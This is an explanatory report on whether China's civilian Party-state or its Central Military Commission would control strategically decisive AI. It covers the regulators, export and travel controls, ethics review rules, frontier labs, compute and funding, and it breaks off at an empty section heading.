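# Who would control China's most powerful AI: the civilian Party-state or the Central Military Commission?

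## What are the two chains of authority, and what does it mean to hold an AI system?

In China's one-party state, the Communist Party makes national policy and the government carries it out. Companies build most of the country's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Civilian bodies of the Party and the government regulate those companies and fund part of their work. The armed forces answer to a separate body, the Central Military Commission (CMC). Xi Jinping heads both hierarchies. If a Chinese developer built a system strong enough to decide a contest between states, either hierarchy might control it, or the two might divide control. The most likely outcome depends a good deal on arrangements that predate AI and, in one respect, predate the People's Republic.

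Political scientists often call this system a Party-state, because Party organisations run both alongside and inside the government's offices. The Party's Central Committee is at the top. Under Article 16 of the Party's constitution (Communist Party of China, 2023, English text), only that committee may decide major national policies. It has to meet only once a year, and between sessions the smaller Political Bureau (Politburo) and its Standing Committee exercise its powers. The general secretary, Xi, convenes both. The civilian and military chains both start from this group.

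### The civilian chain

The Party leadership steers the ministries through Party central commissions, each of which sets policy in one field and coordinates the ministries working in it. The Party has never published a list of these commissions, so outsiders can't be sure how many exist. *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*, by Hope, Johnson and colleagues, reproduces a likely list of ten from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. Two of the ten matter most for AI. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission covers the internet, and its office is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content. The Central Science and Technology Commission covers research, with the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) as its supporting ministry. The science commission dates from a 2023 reorganisation that replaced coordinating bodies under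 the cabinet with Party ones. In mid-2025 Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, led the cyberspace commission and Ding Xuexiang led the science commission.

These commissions are powerful, but Hope and colleagues note that they have no legal means of enforcement, so they need ministries to act for them. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations under which the commissions were to plan, discuss and oversee major tasks without taking over other bodies' functions, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025). Analysts disagree about whether the regulations strengthened or weakened Xi's control. Either way, a commission is meant to decide what should happen, and a ministry is meant to issue the order. The CAC doesn't fit this division neatly, because the same office serves a commission and regulates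 companies.

The ministries belong to the State Council, China's cabinet, which the premier leads. Under the *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (2024), passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, each ministry submits its policies, plans and major measures to the cabinet for approval and can issue orders within its own field. Besides MOST, the ministries most involved in AI are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. Despite its name, the NDRC is a government department, not a Party commission.

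All of these bodies are under the Party. Article 3 of the same law obliges the cabinet to uphold the Party's leadership and carry out its decisions. The South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024) reports that when the legislature revised the law in March 2024, Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of the Central Party School's newspaper, concluded that four decades of dividing work between Party and government had ended. The Party is also present inside each office. Under Article 48 of its constitution, it may form a "leading Party members group" in the leadership of a state body, and that group decides major matters there.

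The Party's authority also extends to companies. Any enterprise with three or more full Party members must have a Party organisation. In a state-owned enterprise, the leading Party group discusses and decides major issues. In a private firm, the Party organisation has a weaker role, chiefly to carry out Party policy and oversee the firm's compliance with the law.

"Civilian" therefore means outside the military chain but still under the Party. The Party runs both chains, so "civilian control" here does not mean control by politicians over soldiers, as readers used to elected governments may assume.

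### The military chain

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the Party's army because the Party had an army before it had a state. The preamble to the 1982 state constitution, last amended in 2018, traces the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 to struggles, "both armed and otherwise", under Party leadership. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Central Military Commission (China)*, a government body took over military leadership in 1949, and the Party had no separate supreme military organ until it re-established its own commission in 1954. AFP's *Xi consolidates military control* (2016) describes the PLA as technically still the armed force of the Party, not of the state.

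Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the armed forces "belong to the people" (Article 20) and the Party leads them (Article 21). The Party's own constitution is blunter and uses the phrase "absolute leadership". Xi used it again at the Party's 105th anniversary, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi stresses absolute Party leadership over people's armed forces* (2026).

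The Party exercises that leadership through the CMC, which since 2016 has had five regional theatre commands directly under it. The CMC is formally two commissions, a Party organ and a state organ, with the same members. By October 2026 its only members were Xi and one general, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

Articles 93 and 94 of the state constitution cover the state commission. Under Article 93, it leads the country's armed forces, consists of a chairperson, vice-chairpersons and members, and operates under a "chairperson responsibility system". Article 94 makes the chairperson responsible to the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee.

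Under Article 92 of the constitution, the State Council, China's cabinet, is responsible to the legislature and must report to it on its work. Article 94, which covers the CMC, includes no duty to report. Article 87 limits the premier to two consecutive terms, but Article 93 sets no limit for the CMC's chairperson. The CMC is not subordinate to the State Council, and the premier has no constitutional power to give orders to a general.

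Having two commissions used to create a small risk of divided command during a leadership change. The Central Committee chooses the Party commission first, and the legislature votes in the state commission four to six months later. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* explains that in a crisis during those months, officers might have had to choose between a new Party chairman and an outgoing state chairman. The state constitution had made the chairman responsible for the commission since 1982, but the Party's constitution had no such provision until a 2017 revision added one and removed the risk.

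### What the chairman is in charge of

Under the "chairman responsibility system", the chairman is in charge of all the commission's work, commands the armed forces and decides every major question of defence and military development. The vice-chairmen assist the chairman. Snape, who lectures in politics at the University of Glasgow, points out that the Chinese term is nearer to "in charge" than to "responsible" in the sense of taking the blame.

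The commission's internal work rules are secret, but a Chinese journal article from 2018 quotes from them. By that account the chairman must approve:

- troop operations and command
- the appointment and removal of senior officers
- military budgets and the disposal of major assets
- the research, development and import of major weapons and equipment

The chairman must also sign every official document issued in the commission's name and approve the agenda before the commission meets. The item on weapons research bears most directly on AI. If the army classed an AI system as major equipment, developing it would require the chairman's approval, just as developing a new missile does.

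Subordinates must ask for instructions on important matters and report back on what they did. Inspectors check compliance, and a separate information service gives the chairman verified reports.

Mulvenon and Snape give different accounts of how much of this is new and how much is a slogan. Writing in *China Leadership Monitor* after the phrase had become prominent under Xi, Mulvenon saw it as another part of Xi's effort to consolidate power. Snape thinks that reading leaves out the procedures set out in dozens of documents, issued over thirteen years, on how information reaches the chairman and how orders come back down. The two views are compatible, and Snape does not claim that the procedures work as designed.

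Under the same constitutional clause, a chairman can hold a great deal of power or rather little, which is a reason for caution about the text. Article 93 already made the chairman responsible for the commission in the 2000s, when Hu Jintao led the Party, but the vice-chairmen had considerable autonomy. Hu did not become chairman until 2004, because Jiang Zemin kept the post after retiring as general secretary in 2002.

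### Where the chains meet

The two chains share authority over defence research. Under Article 14 of the defence law of the National People's Congress, the State Council leads and administers defence research and production. Under Article 15, the CMC decides which weapons systems the forces will have and works with the State Council to lead that research. Article 17 calls for a mechanism for the two to resolve major defence issues together.

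The balance of authority has shifted towards the military. Chan reported in *China's military takes charge of war powers with new defence law* that the revised defence law, in force since January 2021, weakened the State Council's role and expanded the CMC's power to mobilise civilian resources. The State Council kept substantial responsibilities, including defence plans and regulations, research and economic mobilisation. A laboratory working on military AI could therefore have to deal with officials from both chains, each with a legal basis for being involved.

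### Strategically decisive AI

Strategically decisive AI is AI that would give its holder a large and lasting advantage over rival states or domestic rivals. It raises a serious question about who controls China in a way that most AI systems, including most military ones, do not.

"Lasting" is the hardest part of the definition to meet. A model that put China six months ahead until a competitor copied the method would be valuable but not decisive. The mention of domestic rivals also matters, because a system that could reliably identify disloyal officials, or run the security services with far fewer people, might settle a power struggle in Beijing even if it posed no threat to foreign armies.

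It is disputed whether any AI system will ever be decisive. The main argument that one will is that if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could widen faster than rivals can close it. Doubters answer that rivals steal, copy or rediscover most advances, and that an army or an economy takes years to reorganise around a new technology, however good it is. The concept is useful even if the doubters are right, because governments act on what they expect. A leadership that believed a model was about to become decisive would have reason to move it, guard it or take it over before anyone knew whether the leadership was right.

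### Five powers

"Holding" an AI system is less simple than holding a warship. A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and whoever has a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Several bodies can each have a copy. One body can have the copy while another decides what to do with it. It helps to separate five powers:

1. Paying for the system's development and directing it, which includes the choice of what to train and for what purpose.
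2. Possessing the weights and the computers that run them.
3. Approving its uses, or forbidding them.
4. Guarding it against theft, sabotage and misuse by insiders.
5. Giving it orders: setting its tasks from day to day, and stopping it.

The power to approve may matter most in normal times, since a company that ignores its regulator will suffer for it, but possession probably matters more in a crisis. Someone who has the weights and the computers can run the model without permission, while a regulator who has neither depends on others to obey. The guards at a data centre can also take possession of it by keeping its owner out.

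The PLA's stated position on the power to give orders is that a human commander should make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the CMC's official newspaper for phrases expressing this position. The number of articles containing them rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Because the newspaper prints only what the institution authorises, these keyword counts are good evidence of the official line but poor evidence of practice. They also concern the roles of humans and machines within the PLA, not whether the human giving the orders should be a soldier or a civilian.

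A hypothetical contract shows how powers over AI systems can be split between civilian and military organisations. Suppose a private company directs the development of a large model, pays for it with its investors' money, and sells access to the public. A PLA logistics unit then pays the company to adapt a version for planning supply routes, and runs that version on a closed military network. The company and the army each hold a set of weights and guard it with their own personnel. A civilian regulator decides what the public may use the original for, while a military office decides what the adapted version may do. Officers direct the use of the army's version but have no say over the one in the company's data centre.

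Under Article 40 of the defence law, technology that derives from state defence funds and serves national defence is a national defence asset, and the state owns it. The adapted version would probably qualify, but the original probably would not, because it was built with private money. If the company later wanted to sell the adapted version to a shipping firm, Article 42 would apply. It allows civilian uses of such technologies if defence keeps priority, but the general rule is that any non-defence use needs approval from the State Council, the CMC or a body that one of them has authorised, so the permission could come from either chain.

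If the company later trained a far stronger model with its own money, the army would still have only the old one unless its contract covered the new one.

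## Which civilian bodies regulate Chinese AI, and where do their powers stop?

Of the five powers over an AI system, approval is the one China's civilian regulators hold most firmly. They use it mainly when a company wants to offer a product to the Chinese public. The CAC leads these reviews, and how it reviews a new chatbot shows fairly well what it can and can't do.

### Getting a chatbot approved

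The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The law firm White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* lists the seven agencies that issued them, none of them military: the CAC, the NDRC, MOST, MIIT, the education ministry, the Ministry of Public Security (the police) and the broadcasting regulator.

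The CAC's leading role reflects where the rules came from. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, counts the generative AI rules, then still in draft, among China's three most concrete AI regulations. The other two cover recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic media such as deepfakes. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced both to the Party's long-standing worries about online content. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy staff at technology companies then worked out the details, partly through bureaucratic wrangling. The resulting system was designed to manage the content that models produce for the public rather than what the models might be able to do.

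A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if the service has "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for "social mobilisation". A general chatbot open to anyone will normally meet that test.

Companies base the assessment on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but regulators judge filings by it, so companies that want approval have little choice but to follow it. The standard groups 31 risks under five headings: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000.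 At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

Two more question banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones. Many of the legitimate questions concern Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic. These tests of content are demanding, but none measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in a power station's software, so a model with that ability might still pass all three.

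The start-up then applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model, for instance by sending users' questions to it over the internet, only has to register with the local office.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to the regulatory news service MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. It accepted 133 in September and October alone, or more than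 two a day. At that pace, the review looks like routine licensing, and few of those services can be near the frontier.

Once the chatbot is live, the company must show users the name and filing number of the model it runs on. Labelling rules from the CAC and three other agencies, in force since 1 September 2025, also require a visible or audible label on generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms that host the content must check for these labels.

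The CAC also has powers after a service launches. According to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the authorities can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a problem or seriously breaks the rules. The regulator may also examine a company's data practices. In September 2026 the technology site Gizmodo reported that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese developers, had passed users' prompts to Claude, an American model. This account comes second-hand from the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), and it describes a suspicion, with no finding yet against either company.

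Suspension takes the product off the market, which is a serious threat to a business that depends on its users, but it leaves the model on the company's computers. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. The Measures do not require the provider to hand over a copy of the weights.

### What Article 2 leaves out

All of this depends on Article 2, which applies the Measures to services that offer AI-generated material, from text to video, "to the public within the territory of China". It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

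The drafters narrowed the clause during 2023. According to PwC, the draft covered everyone who "develops and uses generative AI products" to serve the Chinese public, directly or indirectly. The final text dropped "develops" and covers only those who serve the public directly. PwC reads the result as a balance between regulating the industry and encouraging it. Both versions applied only to products intended for the public, so neither would cover a model that a company never meant to release.

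The exemption is broad. A developer does not have to file with the CAC under the Measures for a model it trains but does not release, even if its engineers use the model every day to write code or design the next one. For a frontier laboratory, that may be the most valuable use of all. A bank that runs a model for its own staff and a firm that sells access only to customers abroad are also exempt from filing.

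Exempting models that the public can't use makes sense for a content regulator, since a chatbot used only in-house won't spread rumours to the public. It makes much less sense for strategically decisive AI. A developer might well decide not to release such a model, or officials might tell it not to, and then regulators would have nothing to examine through the filing system.

### Is there any rule for a model that stays in the laboratory?

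The national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026. Under Article 20, the state is to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a legal guide, notes that the article sets no detailed compliance obligations. The article gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules, but until they write those rules, it contains no specific requirement that a laboratory could violate.

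A comprehensive AI law could do more. The legislature put AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but The Legal 500 found no official draft, only proposals from academics, including a model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In September 2025, a standards committee guided by the CAC published a second version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, so Chinese officials are plainly aware of these dangers.

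An ethics rule comes closest to filling the gap. On 3 April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates them in full. The measures apply to AI research, development and other activities in China that may pose ethical risks to, among other things, human dignity, public order, or life and health. Their scope does not depend on a public launch, so they can cover an unreleased model.

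The procedure begins inside the organisation. Every company, university or institute doing such work must set up an ethics committee. The head of a project submits a plan covering its funding, algorithms, data, testing methods and intended uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Among other things, the committee considers whether the system will hold up in extreme situations and whether users can intervene in how it runs. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must review approved projects at least once a year, and it can suspend or end them.

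For activities on a special list, a panel of outside experts also reviews the committee's opinion. The list covers models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks, and certain systems that merge humans with machines. A State Council department organises the panel for a centrally owned state enterprise, and a provincial authority does so for a private company. The committee bases its final decision on the experts' opinion and conducts follow-up reviews at least every six months.

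On a plain reading, a powerful general-purpose model probably belongs on that list. The second entry depends on what a model can do, regardless of who has access to it, and any model that writes persuasive prose could influence public opinion. So the claim that Chinese regulation ignores unreleased models was close to true in 2023 but is now too strong.

Under the ethics rule, a committee that the developer appoints makes the first decision and, formally, the last one too. Geopolitechs compares the rule to the continuous regulation of drugs, which seems generous because a drug regulator makes the decision itself. The measures set no level of capability at which training must stop, require no tests for skill at cyberattacks or weapons design, and impose no specific duty to protect the weights from theft. Under Article 26, a project may not even need review by the outside expert panel if a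 filing system such as the CAC's already makes ethical compliance a condition.

If a laboratory discovers during testing that its new model can break into most corporate networks, and decides to keep the model to itself, the CAC has no filing to review. Under the ethics measures, the project's head must promptly report the changed risk, but the report goes to the company's own committee. If the project is on the special list, a significant change in risk should also trigger a new application for expert review, which is how officials would be most likely to find out. Otherwise they might learn of it some months later from an annual report. All of these steps depend on the people running the project to recognise the danger and report it, when they may have strong reasons to carry on.

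It is also unclear what the measures would mean for a military laboratory. They name no exemption for the armed forces, but they define the "relevant competent departments" that supervise the system as departments of the State Council. The CMC is not one of these, so a project under it would have no obvious supervisor.

China is adding more AI rules. In *China's new AI rules*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, the lawyer Zhao describes July 2026 as a milestone, with new developments on ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. Zhao sees a shift from broad principles towards detailed rules based on risk. The CAC's filing process has begun to cover some of these areas, and its autumn filings included one service for human-like interaction. The rules still mostly concern how AI treats its users.

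The state has power over a laboratory even where no specific rule applies. Officials in a one-party state can summon a company's founders whenever they like, and in the summer of 2026 some officials summoned founders to discuss models their companies hadn't yet released.

### Keeping models in the country

Those meetings concerned exports. Reuters reported on them in July, in a story The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees export regulation, led the talks, and NDRC officials attended. Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai were among the companies present. People familiar with the discussions said participants talked about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials also raised the possibility of making any leak or theft of proprietary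 AI technology an offence under the national security law, and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had gone further, proposing a tiered system for open-source AI at a roundtable summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers would have to withhold the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. This last tier would let civilian officials block a model's release because of its capabilities. China has no such rule so far.

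A narrower proposal emerged on 16 October 2026, when the commerce ministry and MOST jointly published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, banning the export of 14 and restricting the other 26, according to the Party-owned newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", or of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, core government work or national defence. They would need permission to export certain chip designs. Because the ban would cover agents that serve national defence, a civilian ministry would be policing the export of technology that serves the armed forces.

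The draft distinguishes between access to a model and possession of it. It covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026). When a customer in Brazil uses a programming interface, the model's weights stay on the developer's computers, whereas running the model on a server in São Paulo requires sending a copy of the weights there. Reuters noted that this approach could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors sensitive transfers more closely.

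The draft controls exempt technology that is already in the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. For other open-source exports, the ministry promised simplified licensing, which implies that they would still need some kind of licence. It is hard to tell from the draft how these two provisions would fit together when a company first publishes a new model. If publication takes the technology outside the controls, a developer could avoid them by making its model open-source.

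This exemption affects who would control China's most powerful AI, because anyone can download published weights. Once a developer has put a frontier model online, both the PLA and the Pentagon can obtain it, and no Chinese body can regain exclusive possession. Many leading Chinese models are already open. A strategically decisive model would be unlikely to stay decisive if its developer published it, so a government that believed it had one would need a stricter rule.

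The draft had not been finalized when public comments closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance since the day it was published. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. It said one purpose was to prevent misuse, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. A Chinese regulator has therefore named a frontier risk in at least the draft of a binding instrument. But the control would apply only to exports, so it would not cover a company that built such a system in Shenzhen and kept it there.

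### Manus and the reach of the planning agency

Civilian officials have not only drafted rules but also undone the purchase of Manus by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports for its user. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, it closed those offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

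The NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, although the buyer was American and the seller was by then Singaporean on paper (China Money Network, *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*, 2026). The order came in April 2026, on national security grounds. Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some users' data from the period since the sale (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

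With this order, the NDRC, a civilian agency, showed that companies could no longer assume that moving abroad would put them out of Beijing's reach. The order stopped an American company from owning Manus, but it did not bring Manus back to China. Nothing in the accounts of the deal suggests that Chinese officials obtained the software or a say in how it runs.

The case also shows two agencies with overlapping roles. According to Reuters' sources, China investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. The commerce ministry handles export control, but the planning agency ordered the deal undone. Three months later the commerce ministry was leading the talks on overseas access, which the planning agency also attended, and in October the commerce ministry and MOST published the draft catalogue. The ethics rules similarly divide authority between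 MOST, which coordinates science ethics as a whole, and MIIT, which leads on AI and interprets the measures.

It is unclear whether this amounts to rivalry. The Carnegie Endowment documented contests between officials over the earlier rules, and it would be surprising if these had stopped now that control over AI is more valuable. But the events of 2026 are equally consistent with a division of labour arranged by more senior officials. Either way, no civilian agency has authority over a frontier model from training to export, and a dispute between agencies would have to go to the State Council or the Party leadership.

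### Keeping people in the country

A copy of the weights is of limited use to someone who can't improve the model, and a small number of engineers hold much of the knowledge needed to build the next one. Officials have tried to keep those engineers in China. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring top AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The controls had begun at DeepSeek earlier in the year, and companies were asking some researchers to hand over their passports (The Next Web, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). Officials chose whom to restrict based on strategic value, regardless of rank or employer (Gulf News, *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private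 firms*).

By September, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed permission even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by the Taiwanese report *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The measures are not a blanket ban, and they may not cover the family of everyone on the list. All these reports rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who mentioned "government agencies" without naming them. It is therefore not known which agency runs the list, or whether the security services or the military are involved.

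The government has meanwhile built a formal legal basis for something similar. In July the State Council issued new exit and entry rules, which took effect on 15 September. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a law firm briefing, sets out three grounds for stopping a citizen from leaving. The relevant one covers people who violate rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. "Competent State Council departments" make the decision. The other two grounds carry limits of six months to three years, but this one has no fixed limit. Officials may also keep the ban secret from its target if they think disclosure would affect national security.

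An exit ban under the new rules requires a violation, but the engineers on the list have not violated anything, as far as anyone has reported. They need permission because of what they know. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the grounds in the exit rules are vague and easily adjusted, and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). If Chong is right, the difference between the rules and the reported practice may not trouble officials much.

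### Control of the model or control of its release?

Civilian bodies hold the five powers only in part. The CAC can keep a model from the Chinese public. The commerce ministry and MOST will probably soon be able to keep certain weights from leaving the country, and unnamed agencies can already keep the engineers from leaving. The controls on weights and engineers amount to a limited power to guard, but they protect against loss to foreigners and do little about misuse at home. None of the rules gives a civilian regulator a copy of the weights, the computers to run them or the right to set a model's tasks.

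A sceptic could reply that a list of formal powers misses how China works. A founder who needs the CAC's approval to sell, the commerce ministry's licence to export and official permission to travel will do what officials ask. Beijing can also press companies through means such as small state shareholdings and guidance on which chips to buy. On this view, regulators effectively control the AI systems because they control the people who run them.

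That is probably right for a company with products to sell in peacetime, but it depends on two conditions. First, officials have to know that the model exists and what it can do, and under the present rules they may hear about an unreleased model late or not at all. Second, the company has to expect that the agency giving the order will still be in charge next month. When several ministries share responsibility for AI and a decision is urgent, a founder may wait to see who else gives orders before complying.

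The regulators directly control only a model's release and export, though they have strong indirect influence over the earlier stages. They could stop a decisive model from reaching the public, and they would have a good chance of stopping its export to the United States. To run it themselves, they would first have to get it from the company that built it. The military, which has its own legal claims on civilian technology, would also have to get it from that company.

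## Who pays for, owns and steers frontier AI development?

The company with China's most powerful AI model changes every few months, so an official or officer who wanted the model would first have to find out who makes it. In July 2026 the leader was probably Moonshot AI, a three-year-old Beijing start-up. Its Kimi K3 model trailed only the newest releases from Anthropic and OpenAI in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By November the e-commerce group Alibaba was contesting the lead, saying its Qwen4-Max had outscored Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not publish that model's weights, whereas Moonshot had planned to publish K3's within two weeks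 of launch.

Several other companies are close behind. Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging app, has a model called Hy4 that its chief executive ranks among China's best (郑, 2026, *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot, which had more than 382 million monthly users (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026, *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing*). DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and the telecoms manufacturer Huawei also build their own models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released one in June that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

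In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, compared with three at the American frontier. Gul thinks this makes China harder to beat because it would remain competitive if one or two companies failed. The number of companies also affects who could control the technology, since a ministry or an army that took over one laboratory would get only one model, which several rivals might match within months.

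Estimates of how far these models trail American ones vary. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a Bank of Finland review. After Kimi K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up.

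Tests of hacking skill don't support Fedasiuk. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. K3 never used one to take full control of the target, while the leading models did so with 20 on average. Hacking is one of the abilities an army would want most, so K3's high general ranking is a poor guide to its military value.

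### Where the computers are

Whoever held the weights would still need chips to run them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations have bought, smuggled, made or rented the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, account for about 900,000. Legal imports and smuggling each account for roughly 450,000. Chinese companies use the largest share, about a million, remotely in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia.

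Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the end of 2025, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which explains most of the difference.

Roughly a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count is rented abroad. Neither a Chinese ministry nor the PLA can take over a data centre in Malaysia, and a foreign government could cut off Chinese users. That third would therefore be unreliable in the sort of crisis where control of AI mattered most.

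Nobody has published a good breakdown by company. In a second estimate for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing that China's AI services and training runs would need, and reached nearly the same total. Corvino counts ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as the five major laboratories, followed by ten mid-sized ones and five state or "military-adjacent" ones. The last group is guesswork, because there is almost no public evidence of how the military uses AI. The agreement between the two totals also depends on Corvino's assumption that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. If the true share were 10%, Corvino's total would double.

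The big platforms probably own most of the computers, judging by their spending, but start-ups own some of the best models. A body that wanted the best weights and enough chips to run them at scale might have to deal with two companies, perhaps Moonshot for the model and Alibaba for the data centres.

### Private money and state money

Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. The national AI fund, the central government's main vehicle for investing in AI companies, has 60 billion yuan for its entire life.

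Like Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are investing heavily. Alibaba invested 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter and 67.8 billion in the one before, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. ByteDance plans to invest up to $70 billion in 2026, or about 470 billion yuan, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the credit-rating firm Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to invest $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025. Their six largest American counterparts will invest more than $785 billion in 2026.

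These figures somewhat overstate the private share. Capital investment includes land and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and the state also provides help that doesn't appear in any fund's accounts, such as cheap land and loans from state banks. The state looks more important over a longer period because it helped create the industry, though companies are paying for the present race. Government guidance funds, which use public money to attract private investors, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford University figures in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. That is less than $8 billion a year, spread over AI firms of every kind.

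The platforms may not be able to sustain their current spending. In the third quarter, Tencent's spending exceeded the cash it took in by 69.1 billion yuan, and Alibaba's by 34.5 billion. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term computing targets because governments were changing their rules on access to chips. If the platforms ran short of money, the state would have an opportunity to buy a larger share of the industry.

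### What the state funds have bought

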